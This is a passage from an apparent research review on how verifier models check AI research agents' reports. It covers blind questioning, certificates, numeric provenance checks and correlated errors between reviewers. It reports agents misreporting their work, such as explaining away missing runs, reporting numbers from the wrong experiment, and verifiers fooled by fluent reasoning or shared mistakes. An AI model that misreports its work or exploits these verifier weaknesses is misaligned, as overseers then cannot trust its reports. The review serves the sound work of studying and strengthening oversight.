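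In the 24-run case, a task-first verifier would take the number 24 from the plan, count the scores and find 20. A claim-guided verifier with the trajectory would find the agent's note that a memory fault caused the crashes, add it to its list of claims and look for evidence in the log. Both would find the missing runs, but the claim-guided verifier would read the agent's explanation before thinking of any other.

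Neither style was clearly better. Task-first review produced the larger gain in three of the four coding comparisons, but claim-guided review was ahead on SWE-bench Verified when the verifier had the trajectory. Because the baselines differed, claim-guided review also had slightly higher final accuracy on Terminal-Bench when the verifier saw only the changes (62.7% against 62.0%).

In task-first review, a verifier that was given the trajectory had it in context from the start, and the only safeguard was an instruction not to trust the agent's reasoning. Zhang and colleagues did not test a verifier that reaches a verdict first and reads the trajectory afterward.

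Their examples of successful review depend more on running new tests than on reading the work, with or without the reasoning. In one, an agent had rewritten an old COBOL program in Python and confirmed that the two matched on its own test cases. The verifier, which had the agent's trajectory, tried a payment larger than the account balance. The Python version wrote a minus sign, which the original never did, and the extra character broke the file's fixed format. Another verifier, which saw only the changes, found a fault in a text-matching pattern by testing a line with the date before the network address instead of after it.

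### Changing only the reasoning

Tu and colleagues had a judge decide whether a model's answer to a question was correct. The judge saw the question and answer either with or without the reasoning that had led to the answer, so only the reasoning text varied. The table covers 500 simple factual questions, of which the small model Qwen3-8B had answered 23.2% correctly. Tu and colleagues report the judge's errors as shares of all answers, and the table converts them to shares of the wrong answers and of the right answers.

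| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, reasoning hidden | Wrong answers accepted, reasoning shown | Right answers rejected, reasoning hidden | Right answers rejected, reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

Seeing the reasoning led the weakest judge to accept most of the wrong answers. Two of the stronger judges caught errors they had missed without it, but they also rejected many more right answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, largely because most of the answers were wrong. If half of them had been right and its error rates had stayed the same, its accuracy would have fallen from 81% to 74%. On questions that required combining several facts, all three stronger judges became slightly or moderately less accurate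 when they saw the reasoning.

The judges also reacted to features of the text that have no bearing on the answer. Tu and colleagues added four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, to the start of the reasoning. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24.4% to 1.0%, although 44.8% of the answers in that sample were correct. Fluent reasoning had the opposite effect. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, every judge accepted more answers with the reasoning than without it. This is a concern for research agents because their notes are likely to be fluent whether or not the conclusion is right.

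Part of the study helps to separate the effect of seeing the reasoning from the effect of judging in the same session. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its own answers when it judged them immediately after writing them. When it judged them in a new session, it accepted 61.7% with the reasoning shown and 53.7% with it hidden. For Qwen3-14B, the three figures were 71.5%, 70.9% and 60.2%. For these two models, the new session barely changed the acceptance rate, while hiding the reasoning lowered it. This contrasts with the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues found in code.

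But accepting fewer answers didn't always make the judge more accurate. When Qwen3-14B acted as a separate judge of its own answers, it was right 64.6% of the time without the reasoning and 61.3% with it. Without the reasoning, Qwen3-8B's accuracy barely changed and Qwen3-32B's was slightly lower.

These judges had to give a verdict immediately, without reasoning first, and a bare answer such as a date gave them little to examine. A verifier with a full report and the record has much more evidence. The agent's reasoning might therefore mislead it less, but might also add less to what it could find out on its own.

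### From code and short answers to research reports

No experiment on research reports appears to have varied only access to the working reasoning. Two come close, but both also varied access to the record.

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, corrupted 25 of 50 claims that their research agent had made in a study of variable stars. A verifier identified the corrupted claims with an F1 of 96.5% when it had the agent's saved history and 26.8% when it had only the report. The history contains code, results and the agents' conversations, so the experiment shows that a verifier needs more than the report, but it doesn't show whether the verifier needs the conversations.

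The same problem affects *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), in which a model looked for four kinds of methodological fault in AI-run projects. Its accuracy was 51.4% with the paper alone, about the same as guessing, and 74.0% with the code and logs as well. The logs contain both the system's responses at each stage and its results.

The experiments on code and short documents are only a partial substitute, and one reason is how they measure success. Zhang and colleagues counted the tasks that agents solved after revision, not the errors that the verifier detected. In one run, the verifier correctly found that a program didn't finish cleaning up after a user canceled it, but the run counted as a failure because the agent ran out of time before it could fix the problem.

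Revision can also raise accuracy when no one has detected an error. In one of the study's designs without a verifier, software sent the agent a message saying that an automated check had found the task incomplete, although no check had been run. Agents that received this message when they stopped, or late in the run if they hadn't stopped, scored 6.0 points higher on Terminal-Bench and 6.2 points higher on SWE-bench Verified. These gains are similar to those from separate review, though designs of this kind cost considerably more. Part of the benefit of review may therefore come from making the agent keep working.

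Song measured detection with planted errors, which are a poor test of what hiding the reasoning achieves. When a research agent makes a mistake, its notes often contain an argument for it that might persuade a reviewer. An error inserted afterward has no such argument, and the original conversation may even contain the correct version, which would help a self-reviewer.

Song's test closest to research writing was informal. A fresh session reviewed a draft of the *Cross-Context Review* paper and found 15 errors, including two serious mismatches between the abstract and the results. A later session checking the references found invented or incorrect author names in 7 of the 15 entries, and the first reviewer had missed all seven. These were natural errors in a research paper, but Song had no self-review of the same draft for comparison.

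Researchers could test this directly in the 24-run case by giving every verifier the report, the plan, the log of four crashes and the 20 scores, but showing only half of them the agent's note blaming a memory fault. They could then compare how many verifiers in each group questioned the 2.1-point gain. To check whether either group was more likely to reject sound work, they could also use a second version of the report that disclosed the crashes and limited the claim accordingly.

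## How a verifier forms its own view

Even a verifier that never sees the agent's reasoning learns the reported answers from the report, and if it goes looking for "74.0", it may accept the first 74.0 it finds. To avoid this, it has to work out what the evidence shows before comparing that with what the agent wrote. The procedure has six steps:

1. Split the report into claims small enough to check one at a time.
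2. Turn each claim into a question that doesn't give away the reported answer.
3. Find a source that answers the question, or recompute the answer from the record.
4. Write the answer down.
5. Compare it with the report.
6. Return "supported", "contradicted" or "not verified", with the evidence.

Current systems carry out some of these steps and skip or change others.

### The procedure in the 24-run case

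A model that splits a report into claims has seen the report's numbers, so it should pass its questions to a new session that gets the plan and the record but not the report. The questions should also be neutral. In the invented 24-run case, "Is the new method's average 74.0?" reveals the number. "What is the average of the eight runs?" hides the number but still assumes the agent's decision to count only eight. A neutral question would be "What is the new method's average, and how many runs is it based on?"

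| Claim in the report | Question | Answer from the record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new method averages 74.0 | What does the new method average, and over how many runs? | 74.0, over 8 runs | Supported |
| The baseline averages 71.9 | What does the baseline average, and over how many runs? | 71.9, over 12 runs | Supported |
| The gain is 2.1 points | How far apart are the two averages? | 2.1 points | Supported |
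| The gain holds "across datasets" | On which datasets did both methods run? | One dataset | Not verified |

The arithmetic is right, but "supported" means only that the report's figures follow from the recorded scores, not that the new method is better. The count of eight is already a sign of the missing runs.

The plan and all 20 scores concern one dataset, so the verifier finds no support for "across datasets". It finds no evidence against the claim either, because the gain may well hold on untested datasets. If the report had said that the agent *tested* several datasets, the same record would contradict it. The verifier therefore has to preserve the report's exact meaning when it splits the text into claims.

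### Chain-of-Verification

The idea of answering questions without seeing the draft goes back to *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023). In this method, a language model drafts an answer, writes questions that could expose mistakes in it, answers the questions, and revises the draft. The same model does all four steps with different prompts.

The paper compares several ways of answering the questions. In the joint form, the model writes and answers them in a single prompt that also contains the draft. In the two-step form, it answers them in a new prompt that omits the draft. In the factored form, each question gets its own prompt, so the model sees neither the draft nor its other answers. Suppose the draft gives the wrong year for the opening of a bridge. In the joint form the model can copy that year, while in the factored form it has to answer from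 the question alone.

This can help even when the model learns nothing new between the draft and the check, because models answer short questions more accurately than long ones. In one of the paper's tests, the model answered about 70% of the short questions correctly. Open questions also worked better than yes/no questions in the factored form, probably because a yes/no question contains the reported answer and models tend to agree with it.

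The weakness of this method is that the model checks its answers against the same memory that produced them. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the model may unknowingly confirm wrong answers, especially in specialized fields such as engineering, and combines the method with a search for outside documents. Memory can't be used to check many of the claims in research reports. For example, a model won't have learned in training what an agent's 20 scores average, so the verifier has to look in the record.

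### Choosing what to check

A long report contains more claims than most verifiers can investigate. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (Wan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepVerifier, which concentrates on the claims most likely to be wrong. It checks the answers of deep-research agents, which browse the web over many steps to answer a question. The runs in the study averaged 8.2 million tokens, too many for any model to read at once.

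DeepVerifier first summarizes the run, listing the sources the agent opened and what it took from each. It then compares the agent's behavior with a list of typical failures, which Wan and colleagues compiled from 555 errors in unsuccessful runs. The most common were source errors, such as consulting the wrong evidence or relying on a generic search. DeepVerifier then writes at most three questions, each tied to a named source. A web agent answers them, and a judge uses the answers to score the original conclusion from 1 to 4.

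Wan and colleagues compared this with two simpler verifiers on web-research questions from the GAIA benchmark. The table shows the counts that correspond to their reported percentages.

| Verifier | Wrong answers rejected (of 42) | Right answers rejected (of 48) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepVerifier | 30 | 10 | 73.2% |
| Web agent that doesn't split up the problem | 20 | 3 | 61.5% |
| Model that looks nothing up | 6 | 0 | 25.0% |

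The F1 gains of 12% to 48% reported in the paper are percentage points. DeepVerifier caught one and a half times as many errors as the web agent, but it also rejected ten right answers, compared with the web agent's three. These false rejections mattered when the research agent used the verdicts to try again. Its accuracy on the full benchmark rose from about 52% to 60.1% by the fourth round, then fell to about 59% by the end, as the verifier kept rejecting some right answers after it had run out of easy errors to catch.

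The web agent that didn't split up the problem had access to the same outside sources, but according to Wan and colleagues, it tended to solve the whole task again and made the same errors as the original agent. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), which describes a team of research agents, similarly argues that a verifier of comparable ability that starts over can add a second chain of errors to the first. Apodex therefore keeps verification narrow by giving its verifier a specific claim, the supporting evidence and the requirement the claim must meet, in a context separate from the main agent's.

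A narrow check depends on choosing the right thing to check. Apodex's verifier receives evidence already selected to support the claim, so it may never look for evidence against it. DeepVerifier chooses its questions after reading a summary of the trajectory, so the system as a whole isn't blind to how the agent worked. The session that answers a question gets only the question and the source, which is closer to the factored form. But DeepVerifier is prompted to use yes/no questions, which worked less well than open questions in Chain-of-Verification. Having to consult a named source may reduce the tendency to answer "yes", though Wan and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of question.

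In the physics system of Morgensztern and colleagues, the solver selects which steps are important enough to send for step-by-step verification, so it won't send a doubtful step it fails to recognize as such. To compensate, a second review covers the entire solution, including every recorded step, once the solver judges the solution complete.

### Finding the answer or recomputing it

When a claim rests on a particular passage, the verifier can check it by reading only the claim and the passage. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* does this for claims that its own investigating agent makes while grading a run. Software compares exact values with the stored ones, and a separate model call judges claims that need interpretation. That call sees only the claim and the cited passage, which should keep the investigator's reasoning from influencing it. If the system can't retrieve the cited source,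 it rejects the claim and returns the reason.

A verifier often has to do calculations to check the numbers in a research report. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used an agent to look for faults in 800 research runs. The agent starts a new session for each run and has the code, logs, data, report and full trajectory. It first checks whether each number has a plausible size and unit. For example, a contact area of 47 square ångströms between a protein and DNA suggests a unit error if the expected value is above 1,000. The agent reruns a calculation only if the number looks suspicious, reading the files can't resolve the doubt, and the rerun would take few resources.

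Every finding needs evidence that someone else can look up, such as a line in the log, a file name or an exact value. A conventional program rejects reviews with too few of these references. It normally also rejects reviews with fewer than 28 findings, which could encourage verifiers to include weak findings.

Fei and colleagues compared the judge with human experts on 50 runs, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge reached a kappa of 0.75 in identifying specific kinds of failure, and 85% of the failures it flagged matched the experts' labels, so the quota doesn't seem to have caused many false findings. A model that read the transcript in a single call reached a kappa of 0.53. The judge could run code but also had more files, so the comparison doesn't show how much the recalculation contributed.

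Rerunning an agent's program can reproduce its mistakes. In one run that Fei and colleagues describe, an agent measured the error of a weather forecast on a grid of 240 longitudes and 121 latitudes. Its program divided by the number of latitudes instead of the number of longitudes, which inflated every error by a factor of √(240/121), or about 1.41. The agent reported an error of 37.9 meters instead of about 26.9. A verifier that reran the program would get 37.9 again and might accept it as correct. To find the mistake, the verifier would have to read the formula or write its own.

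In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), a reviewer from a different model family than the research agent records the results it expects after reading only the title and research question. It then uses the study's records to rerun it and checks that the agent wrote its plans before obtaining the results. An expectation is weaker than an answer worked out from evidence, but a reviewer that has written one down is more likely to notice a surprising result.

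In all five of Fujimura's evaluation runs, the reviewer recomputed the results in the first draft and found problems with their interpretation, which the research agent then fixed. The reviewer recomputes results by running a script that the agent supplies to regenerate its numbers, tables and figures. A successful rerun shows that the paper's numbers come from the code, but the reviewer could miss an error in the code unless it also reads the code.

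### A certificate instead of a score

A verifier should keep a record of this work. Agent-as-a-Verifier, the system of Sun and colleagues, saves a certificate containing the claims, the checks each one required, the evidence and the verdict. Models in six roles do the work, but a conventional program combines their results, so no model can award a pass on its own.

One role writes the conditions for success from the task and basic information about the starting files. It doesn't see the agent's answer, the agent's log or the finished files, so the agent can't redefine success as, for example, passing the tests that came with the task. A critic then looks for wrong work that would meet the conditions and correct work that would fail them. Other roles propose a way to test each condition, run the test and audit the result.

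In one task, an agent had to write a fast program for finding a small matrix's dominant eigenvalue and the corresponding eigenvector. The program passed the benchmark's official tests, but the verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a two-by-two matrix for which the program's answer violated the condition stated in the task. The certificate contains the matrix and the wrong answer, so anyone can repeat the test without trusting the verifier's judgment.

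Sun and colleagues also used the certificates to choose among five attempts at each task. On the 36 tasks with both passing and failing attempts, ranking by certificate put a passing attempt first in 30. With the same model, the method whose scores clustered around 0.5 did so in 24. The comparison may overstate the certificates' advantage, because a tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied attempts had passed, and ties are more likely with a few possible verdicts than with fine-grained scores.

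When an agent could consult the verifier while it worked, it solved 73 of 87 command-line tasks, up from 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks, up from 37. Extra work may again explain some of the gain, since on the command-line tasks the system sent an agent back up to three times if it tried to stop without a certificate. In the selection study, an agent took about three minutes to produce an attempt, but the verifier took tens of minutes to certify it.

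The system's mistakes show that even an elaborate procedure can fail when the verifier checks an answer against the agent's own output. In one task, the agent had to find the document that ranked fifth in similarity to a query. It calculated the ranking incorrectly, and the verifier checked the answer against that same ranking and marked it as verified. The completion checker that reported "41/41" failed in the same way. With a stronger model, the verifier confirmed only what the log recorded and withheld full approval. In another task, however, both models approved a faulty database repair after checking it against the repaired database.

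Both models also rejected a video-processing program that had passed the official tests. The task named three libraries the program could use, and the program also imported a standard Python module. The verifier had read the condition too literally, so its evidence, though plentiful, concerned the wrong requirement.

### Numbers from the wrong experiment

Before comparing its answer with the report, a verifier must make sure both describe the same thing. In its evaluation, *EviGraph* (2026), a system of research agents, requires the metric, method, dataset, way of averaging and experimental setting to all identify the same measurement. If an essential detail is unknown, the judge is not allowed to guess it.

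The rule matters because wrong numbers in agents' papers are often real numbers from elsewhere in the agent's files. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labeled 256 numbers by hand in 18 papers from the *Into the Unknown* benchmark. After setting aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors, they traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right result in the agent's files. Another 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 were not in the files at all.

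Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were misattributed. The sample had a higher share of easily traced numbers than a typical paper would, and after correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues put the misattributed share at 81%. Agents had reported a standard deviation as an average, a baseline's result as the new method's, and a single run's result as the average of several. In one paper, an agent reported that a quantum circuit needed 1.57 times as many operations, but the only 1.57 in the files was a step's running time in seconds.

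The agent didn't necessarily invent the six missing numbers. Some came from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them.

The obvious automated test is to search the files for the reported number. It accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample, because most of them were in the files. Agents' files contain so many numbers that the test also accepted 88% of the values that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had made wrong by changing the last digits.

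They therefore built a checker that also compares words. It collects the words around the number in the paper, *C*, and the words in the label and file path of each matching entry, *E*. The score is

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

The numerator counts the words the two sets share, and the denominator lowers the score of long, generic labels that overlap with everything. If the paper's sentence has six relevant words, the label has four, and they share three, the score is 3/√(7 × 6), or about 0.46.

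A reported number could still score high by coincidence if the file is full of similar numbers. The checker therefore repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are nearby values such as 0.4573 or 0.4593 for a reported 0.4583. It certifies the reported number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's.

One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 in a file under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits" and certified the number, with a match score of 0.38. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which had 24 matches in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting with a score of only 0.11, so the checker didn't certify the number. The human label confirmed that the number came from the wrong source.

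Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the labeling guide, the passage from the paper and the three best-matching entries, and asked it to label each number.

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the number anywhere | 158 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as verifier | About 150 | 19 |
| Checker that compares words and decoys | 78 | 7 |

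The checker was right about 78 of the 85 numbers it certified, or 92%. On papers set aside for the final test, it was right about 27 of 29. But it would certify only about 23% of the numbers in a typical paper. The language model accepted almost twice as many traceable numbers, but also nearly three times as many unsupported ones, all 19 of which were misattributed. The two work best together. On claims not used in tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were traceable.

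The language model's leniency may be related to how the question was posed. The model saw the reported number next to entries that contained the same number, and had to decide whether the match was good enough. If it had been asked to find the average error over three runs without knowing the reported value, it might have found a different number and exposed the mistake. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not test this approach.

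The study's labels have some limits. Both annotators belonged to the research team, and all the papers come from one benchmark. The annotators agreed closely on the 48 numbers they both labeled (kappa = 0.89). But when the first annotator relabeled 20 earlier numbers, five labels changed, all toward "wrong source", so the study may understate how often agents misattribute numbers.

A checker of this kind also doesn't calculate. In the 24-run case, the record contains 20 individual scores but no file with their averages. The checker would find no source for 74.0, or at best an individual score that happened to be 74.0. A verifier can confirm the figure at once by averaging the eight scores.

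### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

The checker left 126 of the 211 numbers uncertified. Of these, 80 were traceable and 46 were unsupported, so anyone who read "not certified" as "wrong" would have rejected more sound numbers than unsupported ones. The 80 misses had little to do with the quality of the research. In 13 of the 37 misses examined more closely, the right source outscored every decoy but fell just short of the required score, typically because the sentence reported several numbers at once. In another 18, a different entry scored higher than the correct one.

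A verifier marks a claim "not verified" when it can't complete the check, perhaps because it lacks a file, a source is behind a paywall, or a test needs software it can't run. "Contradicted" requires positive evidence that the claim is wrong, such as scores that average 72.3 where the report says 74.0.

Agent-as-a-Verifier enforces this difference by requiring conclusive evidence to refute a claim. Weaker evidence against a claim leaves it unverified. But the rule depends on the model applying it. One task required a particular version of a software package, and a fault in the saved log had replaced the output that showed the version number. The verifier found no line with the right number and declared the work refuted. A stronger model pointed out that a missing line doesn't show that the agent used the wrong version, sent the check back and confirmed the version from other entries in the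 log.

A verifier also can't assume that an unverified claim is probably correct. *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, forbids its judge to treat an agent's statement that the work is complete as evidence of a result the judge hasn't seen. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a set of tools for economic theory, puts important claims through a series of checks, starting with those that need the fewest resources. Claims that haven't passed every check stay on a list of open questions, and the paper being written may not present them as settled.

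Some systems have no third verdict. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* marks each requirement as met or unmet, and counts it as unmet if the verifier runs out of budget before deciding. This is reasonable when the verdict determines an agent's reward in training, since an agent shouldn't be rewarded for work that nobody could confirm. In a research report, the same rule would mark "across datasets" as unmet whether the evidence was insufficient or the new method had lost on a second dataset. Only in the first case would the agent need a new experiment to settle the claim.

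## When the verifier shares the agent's mistakes

A verifier can follow this procedure carefully and still approve a false claim, because whatever misled the research agent may mislead the verifier too. Shared errors are hard to notice because the agent and the verifier agree. How often these errors happen depends on what the two have in common.

### Four kinds of independence

A verifier has independence of context if it works in a fresh context, independence of model if it runs a different model, and independence of evidence if it relies on sources or measurements that don't come from the agent. It has independence of authority if neither the agent nor anyone else who wants the report to pass can overrule it or reward it for agreeing.

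Suppose the agent in the 24-run case copied its scoring formula from a web page, and the formula on that page is wrong. Each check in the table is independent in only one respect, and each can miss the error.

| Independent only in | Who checks, and how | How the wrong formula survives |
|---|---|---|
| Context | A new session of the same model reads the same page and sends its findings to the agent, which can ignore them | The model trusts the page for the same reasons as before |
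| Model | Another developer's model takes over the agent's conversation, opens the same page and sends its findings to the agent | The page misleads both models |
| Evidence | The agent itself, still in its own session, runs the benchmark's official scoring program | The scores differ, but the agent blames rounding and keeps its own |
| Authority | A copy of the agent's session, with the same notes and files, can block the report, and the agent can't overrule it | The copy sees no reason to object |

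Only the official scoring program reveals the error here, but catching other errors requires other kinds of independence. A fresh context helps when the agent's own notes are persuasive, like the one where it blamed the crashes on a memory fault. A different model helps when one model keeps making the same bad inference, such as the one about Python's division sign.

Two files can easily look like independent evidence when one comes from the other. The "41/41" completion checker failed in this way because its list of runs was copied from the launcher.

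If the agent can discard the verifier's findings, the verifier may detect just as many errors, but fewer of them lead to corrections. Rewards, by contrast, can change what the verifier detects or reports. A verifier trained with rewards for verdicts the agent accepts could learn to object less, even with a fresh context and good evidence.

### How often two reviewers miss the same error

Suppose one reviewer misses an error with probability $m_1$ and another with probability $m_2$, and the correlation between their misses is $r$. The probability that both miss it is

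$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + r\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

The first term, $m_1 m_2$, is the probability that both reviewers miss an error if their misses are independent. The second term corrects for correlation. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, the standard deviation for a reviewer with miss rate $m$ is $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$. Multiplying the two reviewers' standard deviations by the correlation $r$ gives the covariance, which is the amount by which the joint miss rate exceeds $m_1 m_2$.

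If each reviewer misses 20% of errors, both standard deviations are 0.4 and their product is 0.16. The share of errors that both reviewers miss is then 4% if $r$ is 0, 12% if $r$ is 0.5 and 20% if $r$ is 1. Out of every 100 errors, the first reviewer misses 20. The second catches 16 of those 20 if its misses are independent of the first's, but only 8 if the correlation is 0.5.

The formula follows from the definition of correlation, so it is exact for any two reviewers. Using it to predict assumes that the miss rates and the correlation come from errors like the ones the reviewers will face. It also assumes that somebody acts on an error if either reviewer flags it, and it leaves out the false flags that a second reviewer adds. The formula doesn't extend to three reviewers, because each reviewer's miss rate and the correlation between each pair don't determine how often all three miss the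 same error.

The reviewers' miss rates also limit how high the correlation can be. If one reviewer misses 10% of errors and the other misses 40%, the errors they both miss can't exceed 10% of the total, which limits $r$ to about 0.41. A modest correlation between a good reviewer and a poor one may therefore mean that the poor one catches none of the errors the good one misses.

### Programs that fail together

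Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several programmers write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Engineers' reliability predictions for these systems depended on the versions failing independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same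 million inputs.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the rest gave correct results more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, calculates from the programs' individual failure rates that 127 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

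Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true at the program's limited arithmetic precision. More than one student remembered that three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is zero, but forgot the case of 180 degrees. The shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

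Knight and Leveson doubted that the specification had caused the shared mistakes, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be difficult for everyone, or that compilers and testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If the second explanation also holds for research agents, an agent's self-checks will mostly remove errors that a verifier would have caught anyway, and the remaining errors will be harder than average for the verifier to catch.

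In 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents from five vendors. The agents wrote 23 programs in each of three languages, and 21 of the 69 failed the acceptance test. The table gives the figures that Shape of Code reports for both experiments.

| Programs | Joint failures expected under independence | Actual joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
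| Agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs failed together less often than the students' did, but the gap between expected and actual joint failures was much wider in Pascal and Rust, where the actual number was about 70 times the expected one. That ratio can mislead, because the expected number shrinks very quickly as programs become more reliable. The figures do show that five vendors and a low failure rate were not enough to make the failures independent. All the agents also worked from the same specification. A verifier similarly shares the approved plan with the agent it checks, so if the plan asks for the wrong analysis, both may treat it as correct.

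### Choosing the same wrong answer

When two programs fail on the same input but give different wrong outputs, comparing them at least shows that something is wrong. It is worse when two models give the same wrong answer, because comparing them reveals nothing. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens on multiple-choice tests, using two public leaderboards. On the first, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. On the second, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. The random baseline is a little too low, since both people and models choose some wrong options more often than others.

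Using another company's model made only a modest difference. After adjusting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on errors only 2.2 points more often than other pairs on the first leaderboard and 6.6 points more often on the second. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

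Kim and colleagues then treated one model's answers as the answer key and marked the other models against it. This judge overrated models weaker than itself because it counted a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed. A verifier that works out the answer from its own knowledge risks both accepting the agent's errors and rejecting its correct conclusions.

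Raw agreement is hard to interpret by itself, because two good models will often agree just by being right. Jarmak gives an example with two graders who each pass 90 of 100 items and reach the same verdict on 90 of them. Independent graders with those pass rates would agree on 82%, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The graders' agreement is therefore 8 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 18, which is a kappa of 0.44. Two graders that pass everything agree on 100% of items, even if none deserved to pass.

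Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a similar measure for language models:

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement) counts two models as agreeing only to the extent that they put probability on the same option, so two different wrong answers count as disagreement. A pair of models scores zero if they agree as much as independent models with the same accuracies would.

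Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark open-ended answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

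These results are correlations. Goel and colleagues point out that a causal test would need a way to make one model less similar to another without making it worse, which nobody has yet. Both studies also used models that are now old and exam questions that the models answered from memory. A verifier with the record can run code and open files, so it may be able to correct what it misremembers.

The record helps a verifier less if the mistake is in the reasoning. *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* reports on three models that attempted 15 competition-level problems and checked one another's solutions. Of the 11 errors, eight came from solutions that hit a length limit. In two others, the models independently reached the same wrong answer through the same invalid step. With so few errors, the true share of errors like these two could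 be anywhere from 2% to 52%.

### Shared difficulty or shared defects

In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together*, Zinner (2026) argues that question difficulty explains most of the overlap in language models' mistakes. In data on 395 models, the median CAPA was 0.498. When Zinner used a statistical model to account for each question's difficulty and how well it separates strong models from weak ones, the median remaining correlation was −0.018, or practically zero. In a second test of ten models on 1,500 new questions, a small positive correlation between model families remained.

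If both reviewers miss the same 12% of errors, those errors reach the report's reader, whether the reviewers share a defect or the errors are hard to see. Knight and Leveson likewise tested whether their programs failed together without first asking why.

The remedy for a shared mistake depends on its cause. If a claim is hard to check because the log is missing, a model from another company will probably have the same trouble, and supplying the log would help either model. If one model has a peculiar misconception, replacing it is the obvious fix. Zinner also found that company names hardly predicted which models failed together, so the number of vendors is a poor measure of how many independent reviewers there are.

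Models given the same bad evidence can fail together more often even when their individual failure rates barely change. In Zinner (2026), *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, eight AI services tried to repair corrupted inputs. For each item, the services received either the same corrupted version or separate random draws from the same pool of corruptions. The average failure rate was 59.2% with separate draws and 59.9% with a shared version, but the share of items on which all eight failed rose from 4.6% to 7.0%. Testing the services one at a time would have shown almost none of this effect. However, the items were synthetic, and the study did not meet its own standard for confirmation, partly because the analysis weighted the data differently from the plan.

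In both tests in the first study, switching to a different AI service reduced the overlap in failures more than changing the source of the evidence did. Zinner had predicted roughly the opposite, that varying the evidence would matter more than varying the model. The switch changed other features of the service along with the model, so the result doesn't show which kind of independence matters more, but it suggests that the best choice depends on the task.

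### Eight reviewers that count as fewer than three

Peer reviewers also give scores, and a panel usually averages them. Averaging $n$ scores reduces random error, but by less if the errors are correlated. If each reviewer's error has the same variance and every pair has correlation $r$, the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent reviewers. This comes from comparing two variances. The average of $n$ correlated scores has an error variance of $\sigma^2\,[1+(n-1)r]/n$, the average of $k$ independent scores has $\sigma^2/k$, and setting the two equal gives the value of $k$.

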